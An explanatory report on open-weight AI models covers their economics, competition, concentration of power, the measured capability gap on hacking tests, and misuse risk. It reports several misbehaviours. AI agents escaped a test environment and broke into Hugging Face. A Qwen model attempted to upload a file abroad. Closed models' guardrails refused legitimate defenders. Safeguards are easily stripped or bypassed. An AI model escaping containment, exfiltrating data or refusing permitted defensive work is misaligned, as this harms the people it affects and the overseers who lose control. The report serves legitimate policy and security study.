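Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers would have saved by switching from closed models to available open models that cost less and scored better. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They put the whole market for this kind of model access at $35.1 billion for 2025, which implies a saving of $24.8 billion. Under other assumptions, the estimated saving ranged from $20 billion to $48 billion.

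The calculation treats everything except price and test scores as worthless to customers, a limitation that Nagle and Yue acknowledge. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, suggests several reasons why customers stayed with closed models:

- They had built their work around one model's behaviour and would have had to adjust it.
- They trusted established companies more.
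- They did not know about the latest open models, or wrongly assumed that open models were less safe.
- Closed developers could offer contractual assurances.
- Many of the best open models came from China, which worried some customers.

Buyers who pay more out of ignorance waste money, but others have good reasons to pay more. A hospital, for example, may want a supplier who accepts liability. Prices per token can also mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same task. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so a small error in its figures becomes a large one when scaled up to the whole. Nagle also has a professional interest in the subject as an adviser to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open AI projects.

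Nagle and Yue's reverse calculation is a better guide to what customers actually gained in 2025. If all open models had disappeared, their users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more for closed ones. This estimate leaves out the value of fine-tuning, of models that people run on their own machines, and of what other developers learn from a release.

Customers have since moved to open models in large numbers. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of tokens on the service in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, which works out to roughly eight to ten times as much per token as they paid for open ones.

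Much of the change came from AI agents, which sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents reread their instructions, files and earlier work at each step, so their average request in October was 24 times as long as a person's. At that length, a low price per token matters a great deal. The figures overstate how much of the world's AI work open models do, because one long agent task can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions.

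Open models have a smaller share by another measure. They handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building and hosting websites, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. According to the same article, companies control costs by sending difficult work to expensive models and simple work to cheap ones, including Chinese open models. This helps explain how open models can process most of the tokens while most of the money goes to closed models.

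### Competition among applications and among developers

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, said it expected open weights to help competition among applications more than among frontier developers. With a free model, a start-up can sell a legal or medical product without paying for the original training, but it would still have to spend heavily on chips, data and staff to train a frontier model of its own.

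The agency's view of applications has held up well. Cursor built its coding agent on one of Moonshot's Kimi models, and members of r/LocalLLaMA sell customised models and install them for businesses. The number of companies selling access to models through OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. The average price per token there fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, partly because customers switched to cheaper models.

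The effect of open weights on competition among developers is harder to judge. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have become serious competitors to the American laboratories. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models, most of them open, processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on the service in the week to 22 November. But these companies trained their own models, and other laboratories' published methods probably helped them more than those laboratories' weights did. Distillation probably also helped them more than the weights, if the American allegations are true.

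The leading closed developers have kept their high prices for the hardest work. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert expects the best of them to stay ahead on efficiency because they can design a model, its tools and its servers to work together, while open models have to work in many different settings. So the agency was largely right that free weights would not create new frontier developers, but for everyday work, developers that publish their weights now compete directly with those that don't.

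### Keeping control of a model

People who run a model on their own computers can keep their data private and work without an internet connection. Nobody can withdraw the model or change it without their consent. These benefits are hard to price, so the best evidence for them is what users say. *Open AI in the Wild* analysed about 130 popular discussions on r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to January 2025.

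Reliability and privacy were common reasons for choosing open models. One member complained that unannounced updates to a commercial API had broken their work. Another was using a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information on a local machine. Members also wanted to avoid safety filters they considered patronising, for uses ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play.

Members often struggled with complicated installation and with software scattered across many GitHub projects, which one member called a "usability nightmare". Others found that open models lagged behind closed ones, particularly in languages other than English.

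Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than paying for OpenAI's models. Both could be right, since the $20 did not include the price of the computer. Running a model locally can be very cheap for people who already own the hardware and use it heavily.

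Forum members are enthusiasts, so their comments can explain why people like open models but not how common those views are. The comments also predate many of the models now in use. Running a model locally does not guarantee privacy if the model can use the internet. For example, Cohere reported that a Qwen model tried to upload a file to Beijing.

Control also gives governments and large companies independence from foreign suppliers. If an American or Chinese developer cuts off a customer abroad, the customer can keep using any weights it has already downloaded. But it still depends on the developer to release the weights of later versions. Alibaba, for example, withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max three months after releasing those of Qwen3.8-Max.

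A European company that switches from an American API to a downloaded Chinese model still depends on a foreign supplier, though much less from day to day. Some governments have responded by funding their own models, such as Apertus.

### Do open weights prevent concentrated power?

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay made one version of a broader political argument for open weights. If only a few companies can run the most capable models, they can set prices, refuse customers and decide which subjects users can discuss with them. A government that wants to control how people use AI then needs to pressure only those companies. Once a developer has published the weights, many organisations can run the model, and none can switch off the others' copies.

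Longpre and colleagues tested part of this by measuring how concentrated downloads were. They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring each developer's share (s) and adding up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The concentration index is close to 0 when downloads are spread across many small developers and equals 1 when one developer has them all. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of all downloads. Concentration then fell sharply as individuals and online communities began adapting image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The rise of DeepSeek and Qwen started to reverse this decline in 2025.

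Lambert and Brand's later figures suggest that the reversal is well advanced among language models. Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives in February 2026 is enough by itself to produce an index of 0.48, about the same as in a market with two equal companies. This is less worrying than it would be with closed models, because Alibaba cannot take back the weights. But it gives one company a lot of influence over the information stored in thousands of other models and how those models behave.

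Critics of the argument say that downloads are the wrong measure. *Open AI in the Wild* cites Widder and colleagues, who argue that even the most open releases don't spread the ability to develop AI, because development still takes a data centre. It also cites Seger and colleagues, who found that most releases leave the profits and the important decisions with the developer. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change who owns the data centres, and Nagle and Yue mention an estimate that companies would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

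Few people can run the largest open models, so releasing one mostly transfers power from its developer to cloud companies. Outsiders still gain something, because a customer turned away by one host can go to another, and a government that wants to block a model has to deal with many companies, some of them abroad. Releasing small models spreads control much further, including to people who will misuse it.

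Open weights protect people well against a single company controlling access to an existing model. They do much less to prevent a few companies from controlling future models, because the owners of the largest data centres will still decide what to train and whether to release it. This protection also weakens if the best open models fall far behind the best closed ones.

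## How far open models trail closed ones

In 2026 the best open-weight models could usually do what the best closed models had done two to seven months earlier. This delay, called the capability gap, affects how long a developer can charge extra for a closed model and how long a dangerous capability stays only on servers the developer controls.

### Measuring the gap

The usual method is to give open and closed models the same tests, find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one, and count the time between their releases:

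gap = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model to match it

For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In British and American government tests of hacking skill, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. The gap was therefore 131 days, or 4.3 months.

Estimates of how long open models trail closed ones are imprecise, because a small change in an open model's score can match it to a much older or newer closed model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an error range of about 148 to 159. Two closed models released eight months apart scored within that range: GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at 158.2. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out when they are compared,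 but a gap estimated from one open model is still rough.

The gap shrinks on the day a better open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Gaps measured on release day therefore tend to be smaller than averages over several months.

### The UK study of hacking skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

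The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks that each required a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, while the hardest eight typically need an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

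The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking.

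AISI summarised these results as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, since V4-Pro's result on the network attack implies a gap of more than 7 months. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap narrowed.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, which may partly make up for its weaker skills. AISI ran the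 open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI did not adapt its setup to the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

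The open models had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI cautions that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

### The US assessment of GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its overall ability was further behind, similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, 6.1 months before GLM-5.2.

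CAISI based the overall comparison on 15 benchmarks and 35 models, using item response theory, a method designed for scoring human exams. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. The method assumes a single number can describe a model's ability, which hides differences between, say, its skill in mathematics and in programming.

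Those differences were large for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, that would have put GLM-5.2 at most two months behind. CAISI checked the claim with PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. But on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, it scored 91.4%, about the same as Opus 4.8.

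One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, or let the questions get into the training data, but can't do either with a test they have never seen. But the leading models also all score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher, and PortBench tests a different skill. The results are a good reason to distrust a developer's own estimate of the gap, but they don't prove that Z.ai tuned its model to the tests.

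### General measures

Epoch AI estimated the average gap in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. The gap in its index also grew slightly, from about 7 points to 8. AISI, however, found the gap in hacking narrowing. The two findings are compatible because open models had been much further behind in hacking.

Open models were further behind on Epoch's later tests of particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

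*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same dating method to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Among open models that set a new record, DeepSeek V3 had the widest gap, at 9.8 months in December 2024, and V4-Pro had the narrowest, at 2.2 months. On AISI's simulated network, however, V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March 2026.

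| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Artificial Analysis, general ability** | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| **AISI, narrow hacking tasks** | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| **CAISI, hacking ability** | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| **CAISI, overall ability** | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| **AISI, simulated network attack** | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

Every row uses the same open model and release date, so the whole difference comes from the tests and how the testers used them.

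In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used another Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. He dated each open model from the day its weights became public and compared it only with publicly available closed models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. The lag shows no steady trend across these flagship releases. The best American open model was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

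### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier AISI tests, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. K3 came out 12 weeks after GPT-5.5 and apparently had not caught up with it, though with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

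K3 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it can exploit them. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24% and the leading American models 76%. The American models managed to run code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. The institutes called these results preliminary and based K3's overall hacking score on this benchmark alone. They did not convert that score into months behind the leaders. A large gap in points can amount to only a few months if the leaders have just made a large jump.

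Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer to the frontier on general tests. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Raschka put K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

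Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind in hacking. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. That implies a gap of about five months, which AISI concluded had "broadly held" since its July study. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. Some of the gap was deliberate, since Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing it, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

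### Why the estimates differ

Open models tend to look closest to the frontier on general public benchmarks and furthest behind on private tests, specialised skills and long tasks. Two models that are nearly equal on short questions can be far apart on long tasks, because small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it will complete the task 13% of the time.

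K3.1 Pro's results fit this pattern. It came second on the Intelligence Index at launch but 13th in Agent Arena, where it was still the highest-ranked open-weight model, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, judges models by how people's real projects turn out, using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. It based K3.1 Pro's rank on more than 17,500 long sessions.

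Distillation may also make the gap wider for some skills than for others. A model trained on a closed model's answers mainly learns the skills those answers demonstrate, and a closed model whose safeguards work will provide few examples of hacking. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on exploits.

Estimates also depend on whether the lag is measured from when a closed model first reached a given score or from when it was released. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the score earlier with private models, in which case the gap in what laboratories can do is wider than the gap between their products. Open developers also have unreleased models, but the best-known developers publish theirs quickly. Moonshot, for example, released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access. Measures that leave out models with restricted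 access, such as Mythos Preview, will understate the lead of the best closed developers.

Tests also become too easy over time, which complicates comparisons across years. Once every good model gets nearly full marks, a test shows no gap even if a large one remains. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore divided its comparison into eras and used the benchmarks that defined the frontier in each.

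### What a few months are worth

How much a lead matters to customers depends on the work they need done. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. A company that only needs to sort invoices, for example, loses nothing by using a model six months behind the leading closed ones.

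The gap between open and closed models gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, partly to give trusted defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after access to Mythos Preview began, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 also had a strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months suggests a head start of similar length. After finding a flaw, defenders still have to write a fix and get people to install it before attackers have a comparable model.

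The gap also limits what one developer can achieve by withholding a model. If a competitor publishes equally capable weights five months later, the public goes without the capability for five months at most. The delay could be longer if all the leading developers withheld their models, because competitors could not distil them and would have less evidence of which capabilities were achievable. The measured gaps come from a period when most leading closed models were on sale, so they are a poor guide to how long that delay would be.

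## How open release changes the risk of misuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, cut off their access, correct every copy or withdraw it. The resulting harm depends on what malicious users could already do without the model, and on whether it helps defenders as much as attackers.

### What a developer gives up

Monitoring is useful because a single request often gives no clue to its purpose. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may be the program's author or a thief, and the difference may become clear only after hundreds of requests. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies using Claude to break into networks, which it could do because the work passed through its servers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models people can run privately could change criminal hacking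 more than a restricted closed model like Anthropic's Mythos. In Saxe's view, most criminal groups have no single bottleneck, but a private AI agent could speed up many parts of their work at once.

Blocking accounts is less effective. The fraudulent accounts in the distillation dispute suggest that a determined group can keep opening new ones.

Open and closed release differ most in how far the developer can correct or withdraw a model afterwards. When somebody finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change the service for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, which attackers have good reason not to install. A developer that withholds a model's weights can also decide to release them later, but it cannot recall them once they are released.

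David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites this as a particular problem for open-weight developers, who cannot revise their decision after release.

Refusals trained into a model remain when someone downloads its weights, but further training can remove them. Researchers have found this surprisingly easy, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The refusals may still deter people with little skill or patience, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights should assume that determined people will soon have a version that refuses nothing.

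### The marginal risk framework

An open model that gives a dangerous answer has not necessarily made the world more dangerous, since the same answer may be in a library book. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Their framework has six steps:

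1. **Identify the threat.** State who would misuse the model, how, and against whom. "Cybercrime" is too broad, but "a small gang writing fraudulent emails to hospital staff" is specific enough to study.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Find out how much of this harm already happens with search engines, ordinary software and closed models.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Email filters, for example, stop many fraudulent messages no matter who or what wrote them.
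4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Compare what attackers achieve with the open model and what they achieve without it.
5. **Consider how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Defenders may be able to adapt, perhaps with the help of the same model.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Readers can then see which new facts would change the conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. Many studies showed that a model could produce something harmful but didn't check whether people could find the same thing with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues saw more reason for concern about fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

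Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes describing each type of attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that writes competent attack software may greatly help a lone beginner but add nothing to what a government agency can do.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know how releasing a model would affect attacks on small businesses over the next year. A simple estimate is

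expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In this invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks, and each success causes $1 million of damage. Attackers using older open models succeed 2% of the time, so the expected harm without the release is $20 million. The new model would raise the success rate to 3%, but defenders would also use it and prevent a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected harm with the release is therefore $24 million, and the marginal risk is $4 million.

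The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Harm without release | Harm with release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original assumptions** | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| **Older tools succeed only 0.5% of the time** | 5 | 24 | +19 |
| **Older tools succeed 2.8% of the time** | 28 | 24 | −4 |
| **Defenders prevent no attacks** | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| **Defenders prevent 40% of successful attacks** | 20 | 18 | −2 |
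| **The release attracts 500 more attempts** | 20 | 36 | +16 |

The quality of the substitutes moves the result from a benefit of $4 million to a cost of $19 million, although the new model is equally capable in both cases. People who agree about the new model can still disagree about the substitutes, because a closed model of equal ability is a substitute only if criminals can get it to help them. The second row fits the view that safeguards on closed models work well and leave attackers with poor tools, while the third fits the view that criminals can easily trick those models or buy stolen access.

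Marginal risk also becomes misleading when many developers use it one after another. If ten releases each raise expected harm by 5% over the tools available at the time, every developer can accurately call its contribution small, yet together they raise expected harm by 63%. Measuring from a fixed date would capture the whole increase, but it would also count the first nine releases' added harm against the tenth developer. Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on a baseline.

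### The case for holding weights back

Seger and colleagues made an influential case for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought that most models were safe to release but that some of the most capable might soon be too dangerous to release, at least at first. They considered open-source software a poor guide to releasing models, because its maintainers can repair a reported flaw and users can install the new version. When a model helps people commit fraud or make a weapon, the weakness is in the outside world, and society may need years to fix it.

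The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that open weights benefit researchers and people with few resources. But it warns that developers cannot recall released weights, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse outside a monitored service is harder to prevent or trace.

Zhang adds that in computer security, an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. Zhang also cites an early poll suggesting that experts increasingly agree that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. This argument is strongest for organisations that are slow to repair their systems, such as a hospital with old equipment or a firm with no security staff. It is weaker for a company like Google, which can update its browser on most users' computers within days.

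### Substitutes, defenders and scrutiny

Opponents of restriction reply that attackers already have other tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers without a model like Mythos could find many of the flaws it found. The security company Aisle claimed that its system outperformed Mythos on several tests, although it has a product to sell. Experts can use these tools effectively in place of an open model, but beginners cannot, and an open model may let them do what previously took years of training.

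The argument from substitutes also applies better to the second open model of a given ability than to the first. Anyone who wanted to attack a network with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 could already use GLM-5.3. But when GLM-5.3 came out, only closed models were as good at hacking, and Barry estimates that some of them were months older.

A second reply is that defenders need capable models that will do what they ask. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American closed models, but the models' guardrails blocked their requests, which can look much like an attacker's. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

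The incident is good evidence that safeguards can fail the people they are meant to protect when those people most need help. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because OpenAI had already made a version of GPT-5.5 more permissive for security work, and closed developers can approve trusted defenders in advance. But open weights solve two remaining problems. Small organisations may not think to apply for approval until they are under attack, and a company may be unwilling to send evidence of a break-in to another company's servers, particularly if the other company's agents were responsible.

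Public scrutiny is better at finding an open model's faults than at fixing them. Supporters compare open models to Linux, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs, and outsiders have learned a lot about GLM-5.3 by testing its published weights. But a programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can usually see the faulty lines and rewrite them, while nobody can read a model's weights that way, and no repair reaches all the altered copies.

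Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on restriction and now works at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that preventing concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. This is consistent with the paper, because preventing a few companies from controlling AI is a benefit to weigh against the risk of misuse, but it doesn't make any particular model less dangerous.

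Nearly all the prominent participants in this debate have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose business to free ones, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, which would run on chips that Nvidia sells. Z.ai is trying to take customers from the American laboratories. These interests don't prove anyone wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to tests by government institutes and other organisations that don't sell models.

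### GLM-5.3

The dispute over GLM-5.3 began with its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In June 2026 the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, which used a wider set of tests, rated it well below the strongest American models.

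In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had made by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on a larger set of tasks, including hacking in simulated environments. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and confirms flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (83.8%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model exploits known flaws, it scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score and well above Kimi K3's, but far below Mythos 5 (78.0%) and Sol (76.5%).

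Z.ai ran these tests itself, but Japan's AI Safety Institute later also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The gain in writing attacks is more worrying than the gain in finding flaws, because defenders need to find flaws but have less use for working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes the increase as larger than Z.ai intended. The company rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew even faster.

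Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access under controlled conditions. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

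Z.ai presented the model as an "open shield" for defenders. It claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan open-source projects. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source programmers, not only to the organisations that a few closed developers select.

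Z.ai listed three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are normally part of the service around a model, so people who download the weights can leave them out. The training to reject malicious tasks is part of the weights, but further training can remove its effect. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. The two weeks gave partners time to look for flaws and Z.ai time to improve its own service, but did little to limit what a determined attacker could do later.

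On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". This was a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Z.ai published the weights later that month.

CAISI tested GLM-5.3 and on 17 September called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In a report Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

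The comparison with Claude is relevant to people who use GLM-5.3 unmodified, especially those without the skill to alter it. It is less relevant to capable attackers, who could have retrained GLM-5.3 even if it had resisted every technique in the test. The bypass rates also measure how readily the model helps, not how much damage that help causes.

The security company Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular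 reviewed. Tests on well-known programs may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar ones. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem may not much change how open and closed models rank against each other.

In October, Epoch AI tested whether a hacker with limited means could use GLM-5.3 against people who had not yet received the latest security updates. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. No company hosting the model blocked the work, though the researchers described it only as a security exercise. Large open models are hard to run at home, so hosting companies could in principle do some of the screening that developers give up by releasing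 the weights.

In the same experiment, GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on the attempt. The Firefox attacks were cheap only after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing. The researchers reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October.

In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Lambert was the most direct critic of this alarm. He argued in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability and that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public evidence of much change. He thought even an accidental release of Mythos itself would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

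A wave of serious software flaws came to light soon afterwards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also pointed out that a criminal with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

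### Attacks and defence so far

October's software flaws are poor evidence against open weights. Two of the most serious were in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. According to The Next Web, security researchers found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models and reported them. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had succeeded only against servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged at the end of October that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far and that there had been no major damage, but he did not expect that luck to last.

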